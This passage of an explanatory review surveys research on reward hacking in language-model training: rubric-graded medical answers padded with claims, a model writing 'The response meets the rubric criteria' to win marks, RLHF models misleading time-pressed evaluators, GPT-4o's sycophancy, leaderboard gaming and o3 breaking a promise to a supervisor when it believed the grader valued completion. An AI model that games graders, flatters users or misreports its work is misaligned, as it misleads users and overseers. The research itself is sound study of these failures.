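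With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5, a drop of 1.6 points compared with 4.1 without them. The judge's own score ended lower than it did without the penalties, as one would expect if part of that score had come from the habits.

These numbers make the gain look more certain than it is, because GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and marked the benchmark. A model trained to avoid what GLM marks down will do better when GLM is marking. No human readers compared the stories, and no other model marked them. For a second task, in which the model replied to counselling clients, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models mark the same conversations as GLM. The advantage was at least as large under their marking as under GLM's.

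On the counselling task, they also tried to repair the judge by retraining it with about 15,000 extra pairs in which the losing reply showed one of the habits they had found. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and training against the new judge again raised the scores it gave while quality fell. The habits were mostly different this time. Retraining had removed the known weaknesses but left others that could not be seen in the accuracy figure.

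### Whether a story can be better than it seems

Most of these failures don't depend on the questionable idea that a story has a quality separate from how much people like it. A learned judge can be wrong about what readers like, and nobody needs a theory of literature to reject gibberish. It is harder to say whether readers can be mistaken when they themselves prefer one story to another.

Readers can change their minds about a piece of writing. David Hume observed in his 1757 essay on taste that florid writing pleases at first but soon loses its appeal, and advised critics to read a work more than once before judging it. Quick comparisons favour writing that pleases at first. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs, they noticed that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke. One popular story, just 50 words long, describes a singer bowing to thunderous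 applause and then reveals that she is washing her hair. The joke is good, but it may be less enjoyable on a second reading.

Persico-Shammas (2026), in *LLM Creative Writing*, makes a similar complaint about the claim in a New York Times quiz that many people prefer prose by language models. He writes that he chose the human passage every time because it "sparkled on more than just the surface level". One blogger's choices prove little about readers in general. But a developer could test whether model prose appeals only on the surface by asking people which passage they prefer at first and again after a week or a second reading. If the answers differ, training on the first answers will produce stories that people like less over time.

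Experts are another possible standard. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by the psychologist Teresa Amabile as evidence that expert readers agree closely when they rank prose and poetry. Such agreement suggests that literary judgement isn't pure whim. But the experts could still be wrong, because people with the same education can share the same prejudices, just as two reward models can share a weakness.

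Experts and ordinary readers may also want different things, and neither group is the right judge for every purpose. A thriller publisher has good reason to care what thriller buyers like, while a literary prize may exist to reward books that most buyers would overlook. Forum votes don't measure either group's taste exactly, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that they also depend on the time of posting and the author's reputation.

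To check whether a score still reflects quality, a designer therefore has to decide whose opinion counts and when to ask for it. The designer can then compare the score with facts such as whether a magazine's subscribers finish its stories and remember them a month later. Even careful readers with plenty of time will still disagree to some extent. A single score hides that disagreement by averaging it, and a model trained on the average may write inoffensive stories that nobody loves.

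Some of the harm comes from repetition across stories. A reader might rightly enjoy one story of galactic destiny in which a short speech wins over the villain. The tenth such story would be tiresome, but a judge that scores each one separately can't account for the other nine.

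## Expert answers graded against a rubric

A developer can list in advance much of what a good answer to a medical or scientific question should contain, but can hardly do so for a story. In rubric-based training, a learned judge checks each answer against every criterion on such a list, and the results determine the reward.

### From one grade to many verdicts

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed an influential version of the method at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, they had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, usually with a good answer to work from. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes 16 answers to a question, and a second language model, the grader, gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion for every answer. A formula turns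 each answer's verdicts into a reward:

reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale, from 0 to 1. Training favours answers that score above the average for their question.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a rubric for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer earns 10 points for saying that pure water doesn't have a pH of 7 at every temperature, 9 for saying that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 for advising people to report the temperature along with the pH. If these were the only criteria, an answer that met the first and last would earn 14 of 23 points, a reward of about 0.61.

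There were good reasons to expect a rubric to be harder to game than one overall grade. A grader who forms a general impression can give credit for length or a confident tone, but neither helps an answer meet a criterion such as stating that a reaction absorbs heat. Developers can also read the verdicts to see what earned the reward. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric helped grader models of every size tested to tell an answer approved by medical practitioners from a deliberately damaged version, and helped small models most.

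On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a model trained with the best version of their method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a single overall grade. This may overstate the gain, because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. On a multiple-choice science test, where the correct answers are known, the gain was up to 7%. The grader in the best version read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten, rather than using the formula above.

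### Credit for criteria the answers don't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also mostly from Scale AI, examined what such training rewards. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Their reference judge was a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Every 25 training steps, the panel applied the same rubrics to answers to 300 test questions.

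To separate improvement from exploitation, they looked only at criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%.

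| Grader used in training | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical training with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things the whole panel said were missing. This is a strict definition of false credit, since it excludes any credit that even one panel member agreed with. However, the false share of new credit can also rise because a model runs out of genuine improvements, so the rise doesn't prove that false credits became more frequent.

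HealthBench scores, which came from a separate grader, show that quality did fall. When the medical model was trained with the weak grader, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, a pattern typical of overoptimisation. When it was trained with the strong grader, its score reached 0.316 by step 450. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in exploitation under the weak grader, so the problem wasn't confined to small models.

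The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, they counted something the answer only implied, or they accepted a related point in place of the required one. As an example of the first kind, a criterion might require an answer to recommend a drug and explain why, and a grader might give full credit for the recommendation alone. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of the three kinds was nearly the same.

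### Better with the rubric, worse without it

The strong grader's grades were mostly right, but the medical model trained on them still got worse in important ways. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained model with the original on 500 medical questions. Panel judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they did not.

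The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and, above all, less concise. All three judges gave the trained model a lower overall rating.

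The judges' instructions probably increased the difference. Judges were to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but not neutral. The difference also depends on the questions. On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the original model's.

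*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with other models, and repeated the training three times. Two judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric. In medicine, one preferred the untrained model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in 94%. Both almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing. They disagreed about science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so a judge without a rubric is hardly a dependable measure of quality either.

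### Virtues are easier to list than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what rubrics leave out. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics by what each one checks. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6%.

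The imbalance arises because an expert can more easily list the facts a good answer should mention than foresee all the ways an answer could be misleading, bloated, overconfident or slightly wrong. Whoever writes the rubric can penalise only the faults they think of in advance.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 16-criterion rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Two criteria require a brief answer that stays on the subject, but others require a section headed "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical names for the condition, each used at least twice. A one-sentence answer would be more useful to a parent who wanted to know the age range, but it would fail most of the criteria.

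In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the criteria that require a grader to check correctness carried 3.6% of the weight. Suppose a model adds ten sentences to an answer, each with a 30% chance of meeting a new criterion worth 2% of the total. On average, this raises the score by 6 percentage points. False sentences can lower it by at most 3.6 points, and once the answer has failed a criterion that forbids incorrect statements, further errors don't lower the score.

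The trained medical model's results fit this calculation. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. It met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the presence criteria met. The answers may therefore have become less accurate mainly because they contained more claims.

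This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with more weight on faults, which would have tested the explanation directly, and they ran each setting only once. They also relied on a panel of models to judge quality, and the panel may share some of the training graders' weaknesses. The panel's models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with one another, but that comparison used different questions and rubrics, and answers from older models.

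### Buying back the points for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum itself. An answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the points by meeting several easy ones. A doctor wouldn't accept a reminder to drink plenty of water as making up for failing to tell a patient that they need an ambulance.

The researchers measured this incentive before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

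As expected, training raised one model's score on the kind of rubric it was trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by physicians, which the researchers kept out of the training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

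Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of the loss, so length alone wasn't the cause. Scoring the criteria in groups, where an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, recovered about a third of the loss. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the wording of the criteria stayed the same and only the scoring rule changed.

The full version of this repair also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. This version raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, but that is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. An answer can still make up for points lost in one group with points from another, and someone has to think of the conditions that cancel points.

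### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show what can happen when a reward depends only on whether certain features are present. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words. No judge read the answers, and the model received no reward for answering correctly.

| Measure, over 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
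|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Answers that ended with a clear yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |

The trained model sounded more like a lawyer and almost never committed to a verdict. Sahoo and Shenk named this the Saul Goodman effect, after the television lawyer. They argue that giving no verdict is the best policy under such a reward, because a verdict adds nothing to the score and an answer containing only a verdict scores badly.

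A simpler explanation is that many answers may have been cut off before the verdict. The model had to put its verdict last and could write no more than 256 tokens. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens, and by the end of training most answers reached the limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to a verdict or ran out of room, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it.

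When the trained model gave a verdict, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. This rests on about 35 answers, too few to show whether its legal reasoning had changed. Either way, the reward had encouraged the model to write at length and leave out the verdict, which the user needed most. A rubric that gave heavy weight to the correct verdict would have penalised that omission.

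### Claiming to have met the criteria

A model can also earn credit by claiming that its answer meets the criteria. Wang, Shi and colleagues first trained a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, then gave it rubric-based training on science questions. After 600 steps of the rubric-based training, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for mentioning the rubric or commenting on their own correctness, structure or length.

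One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave the answer full marks. Another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, got 0.648.

Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, instructing it to give no credit for such claims alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of it had depended on unsupported claims. The stories discussed earlier contained similar claims about how well they had fulfilled the request, but here the grader accepted the claims even though it had specific criteria to check.

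The habit may have come from the imitation stage. The stronger model had seen the rubric and had been told to maximise its score, so its answers may have included such claims alongside real content. A second model instead wrote its own answers, while the stronger model, which could see the rubric, guided its choice of each word. After the same rubric-based training, the search flagged only 1.7% of this second model's answers, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 on regrading. This suggests that a model's earlier training affects which tricks it later learns.

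Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such weaknesses by adding a bonus to the rubric score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus. With a bonus for self-praise, a model trained on HealthBench's medical tasks fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on that benchmark. Without the bonus, it rose to 47.4.

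In these experiments, models exploited a bonus for a habit sooner if the habit already tended to appear in good answers. On a set of instruction-following tasks, they began exploiting a bonus for certain words after about 116 training steps, but took about 478 to exploit one for self-praise, which was more common in poor answers. A short trial may miss a weakness that a longer training run would reveal.

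### Better graders and an earlier stop

The most obvious fix is to use a stronger grader. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, this roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and reduced it by about four-fifths in science. But even a grader that applies the rubric perfectly can't penalise a fault the rubric doesn't mention. Stronger graders are also expensive to use, because they have to read every answer the model writes during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that their stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, and they could afford to use it only for periodic checks.

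Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

self-internalisation gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

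The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the answers the model writes without seeing the rubric become more like those it would write with it. Under the weak grader, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training grader's scores kept rising almost to the end, so they gave no useful signal to stop.

Stopping training at the right moment avoids the later decline but doesn't raise the peak. The signal also misses whatever the rubric misses, because it compares the model with a version of itself that is trying to satisfy the rubric. Under the strong grader, the gap between the two kept closing until the end of training, so a developer who relied on the signal would have kept the final medical model, even though judges without the rubric rated its answers worse than the original model's.

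### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues try to make a rubric a less predictable target. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them is fair.

Dropping criteria at random doesn't change which answers the training favours on average, but it adds noise, mostly to the scores of answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Suppose each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped. An answer that leads by 10 points on one criterion keeps either the whole lead or none of it, so its lead has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the same lead comes from ten criteria worth one point each, the standard deviation is only about 1.6. In theory, a trick that satisfies one criterion should therefore be harder to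 learn than a broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

GPT-4o-mini graded the models during training, and a stronger model measured their quality. Dropping about half the criteria raised the largest model's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on hard medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions. Peak scores hardly changed, so the method would add little if training could be stopped at the peak. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were dropped.

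The medical gains may be partly luck. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran almost every setting once. The one they ran twice, 50% dropout on a medium-sized medical model, averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science gain for the largest model is bigger than the difference between those two runs, but it also comes from a single run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one may remain when the other is removed. If each of two has a 50% chance of being removed, both are removed only 25% of the time. A variant that removes similar criteria together scored higher in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the medium-sized medical model, came from the later of two pairs of runs. In the earlier pair, the variant scored 1.1 points lower.

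Neither version can add a criterion the rubric lacks. The stronger judge also used rubrics, so these scores would not show whether the answers had become bloated or inaccurate in ways no criterion covered.

### Attacking a rubric before using it

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the missing criteria by revising the rubric before training begins. One language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If another model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

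One example is a question about the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the city's name. The attack exposes this gap, and the revised rubric also checks the location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested their rubrics on pairs of answers in which the better one was already known. The rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. When the attacking model only described possible defects, without writing an answer that had them, accuracy was 71.7%. Faults seem to be easier to find in an actual bad answer than to list without one.

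Training on the revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. These results are only indirect evidence that the method prevents gaming, because the researchers didn't track whether quality fell as training continued. The attacks also stop before training starts, so a model may later find a trick that the attacker missed. The penalties for overused story habits, described earlier, avoid this problem by adding criteria during training. If the model that confirms defects makes a mistake, that mistake can also end up in the rubric.

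*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) suggests that such mistakes could matter a lot. It tests whether machine-written rubrics reward an honest answer over one designed to exploit the rubric, using impossible tasks that each come with a record of what an answer may and may not claim. On 45 especially difficult tasks, even the best set of rubrics was exploited 36% of the time. But for one set of rubrics, with the same answers and scores, the measured rate was 33%, 67% or 76% depending on how the researchers checked for exploitation.

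## Chatbots tuned to please human raters

A developer who distrusts learned judges can ask people to rate the work instead. This removes the gap between the judge's score and what people would say, but not the gap between what people say and how good the work is. A chatbot can widen the second gap by making its mistakes harder to notice, or through sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

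In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters usually read only a tiny share of a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model trained on their ratings scores the rest, so the chatbot can still pick up their tastes and blind spots.

### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes a model better or just more convincing. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth.

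In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, could consult the story but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most people would need about fifteen minutes to read the story. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so they had no reason to be generous.

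The reading model was trained against two reward models, one fitted to human judgments on this kind of task and the other to votes on chatbot answers in general. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which stood in for the few simple tests that people tended to write.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
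|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued for one answer throughout, whereas the original model sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. The trained programming model wrote tangled code. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

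Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models were right more often, but approval from the evaluators, who had overrated a model that hadn't improved, rose only slightly or even fell.

This result is weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the story at all. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't identify correct answers, training could only make the model's arguments more plausible.

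Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time showing the full story to both models. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the gain.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a fair reason to limit what the judge knows, but a poor one for hiding the story from the model that has to answer, which no developer would do on purpose. The paper doesn't mention either restriction.

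Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Despite the bugs, the evaluators did approve more wrong answers. The study therefore still shows that people short of time can be misled by a model whose training rewarded only persuasion, but it doesn't show that normal training produces such a model.

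### The update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger is real and say it has already appeared in products that learn from their own users. Paid evaluators are asked whether an answer is right, whereas users may click thumbs-up because the answer praised, for example, their business plan.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

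OpenAI published two explanations within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and had overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

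An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users would give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is the main signal plus w times the users' rating, the honest reply scores higher as long as w is below 0.5. Starting from w = 0, two changes that each add 0.3 would pass if tested separately, but together they raise w to 0.6, and training then favours flattery. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

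Before its release, the update generally did well on offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers, who talked to the model to judge its behaviour, said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the users in the trial had liked it.

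That trial was a weak check on this problem. OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the trial partly repeated the signal that the update had added to training. If users enjoy flattery, a model trained on their clicks will do well in a trial that counts their clicks. The testers came closest to being independent judges, because they compared the model with a written description of how it should behave.

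OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. The change to feedback addresses the cause most directly, but long-term satisfaction takes months to measure.

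### Votes on anonymous answers

Users' opinions also determine how chatbots rank in public. On Chatbot Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the scores had come to influence billions of dollars of investment.

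In August 2024 the site's operators tried to find out how much of a score came from presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the answers to the formula. In its simplest form, with length as the only feature, the corrected version is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γz)))

Here s is a model's strength and z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. The coefficient γ, estimated from the votes, measures how much voters favour length. Suppose γ is 1 and two models are equally strong. If one writes an answer three times as long as the other's, z is 0.5 and the longer answer should win about 62% of the time. The formula attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model's strength.

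The full correction also accounted for headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than any kind of formatting.

The correction can go too far, because a longer answer may win by explaining more, and the formula can't separate useful detail from padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would be needed to settle it. The correction also covers only the features somebody has listed. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes how the site's operators extended the method to emojis and positive or negative tone because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. A rival leaderboard also corrects for loading time, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown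 Tech Report*.

Few voters check facts. Surge AI, which sells data labelling and so has an interest in the result, reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer contained an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Many pairs of answers are close, and the company chose its own standard, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that voters were wrong half the time.

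### Twenty-seven versions before a launch

These doubts became a public dispute after Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Surge AI says that Meta had tuned a version of Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, specifically for the leaderboard, and that this version answered a request for the time with bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site in the run-up to the launch. The site let developers test versions under false names and publish only the score of the one they chose. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of essays, with thousands of voters as the judge.

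Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the site twice under different names and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the first two scores are within each other's margins of error, but picking the highest of several noisy scores favours those that such errors have raised. If the margins of about 20 points are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10, and the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

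LMArena estimates that 50 private tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It rejects a much larger figure from Singh and colleagues' simulation because the result depended on how much they assumed the versions would vary. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

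New votes remove this kind of error, which is the regressional effect described earlier, but they don't correct for voters' tastes. If Meta's 27 versions really differed, and voters liked the one with the most emojis, then new voters will probably like it too. Its score will stay high, but it will still measure what appeals to people who compare two answers and move on. LMArena argues that any sizeable rise in score has to come from substantial improvements to the model, but this assumes that the voters' favourite is the best one.

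The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say only a few companies knew they could test many versions privately. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

Another dispute is about training on data from the site. Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's. That correlation comes from models that had not been trained for the test in this way, so it may not hold for a model that has.

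### A habit or a pursuit

A chatbot's flattery may be just a habit, learned because flattering replies earned more reward in training. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and supplying it. Both models would flatter a grader who likes flattery, but if the grader stopped liking it, the first would continue and the second would stop.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this difference. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took copies of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They then trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles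 and internal memos, to give it a belief about its grader.

Telling a model only that the grader likes something would prove little, because the model might conclude that users like it too. The documents therefore gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the leadership insisted on honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each model then faced a coding task that it couldn't complete without a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

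| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late model broke its promise about as often in the first condition as it had before reading any documents. The documents mainly showed that it would keep its word if it thought honesty earned the reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, had similar results.

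Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, copies of the model from later in training sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership, the stage of training made comparatively little difference. The training had therefore increased the grader's influence in particular, not the model's general willingness to please.

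The grader in these documents graded code automatically, so the experiment doesn't show that o3 pursued the approval of human raters. It also covers only one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The invented documents may have changed the models in other ways too. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, though less reliably for the model trained to please users.

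OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o don't specify which kind of sycophancy it had, and a habit would explain everything they describe. The difference affects the repair, because a developer can train a habit away by penalising it, but a model that pursues approval may instead learn from the penalty that this grader dislikes flattery, and may flatter people again when it predicts that nobody is checking.

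### Help for the judge

Developers can also try to make people harder to fool. One way is to have a second model point out possible errors in each answer for the person to check. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate should help if exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators had three minutes to search a whole story, and nobody argued for the other answer. An opponent could have spared them the search by quoting the one paragraph that contradicted the model.

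The studies that Wen and colleagues cite disagree about whether debate helps people. Parrish and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a two-turn debate didn't help people with hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 reported that debate did help, and Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' critiques can help people catch bugs in code written by other models. Wen and colleagues object that most research of this kind hasn't tested subtle errors that mislead people, which are the ones that matter here.

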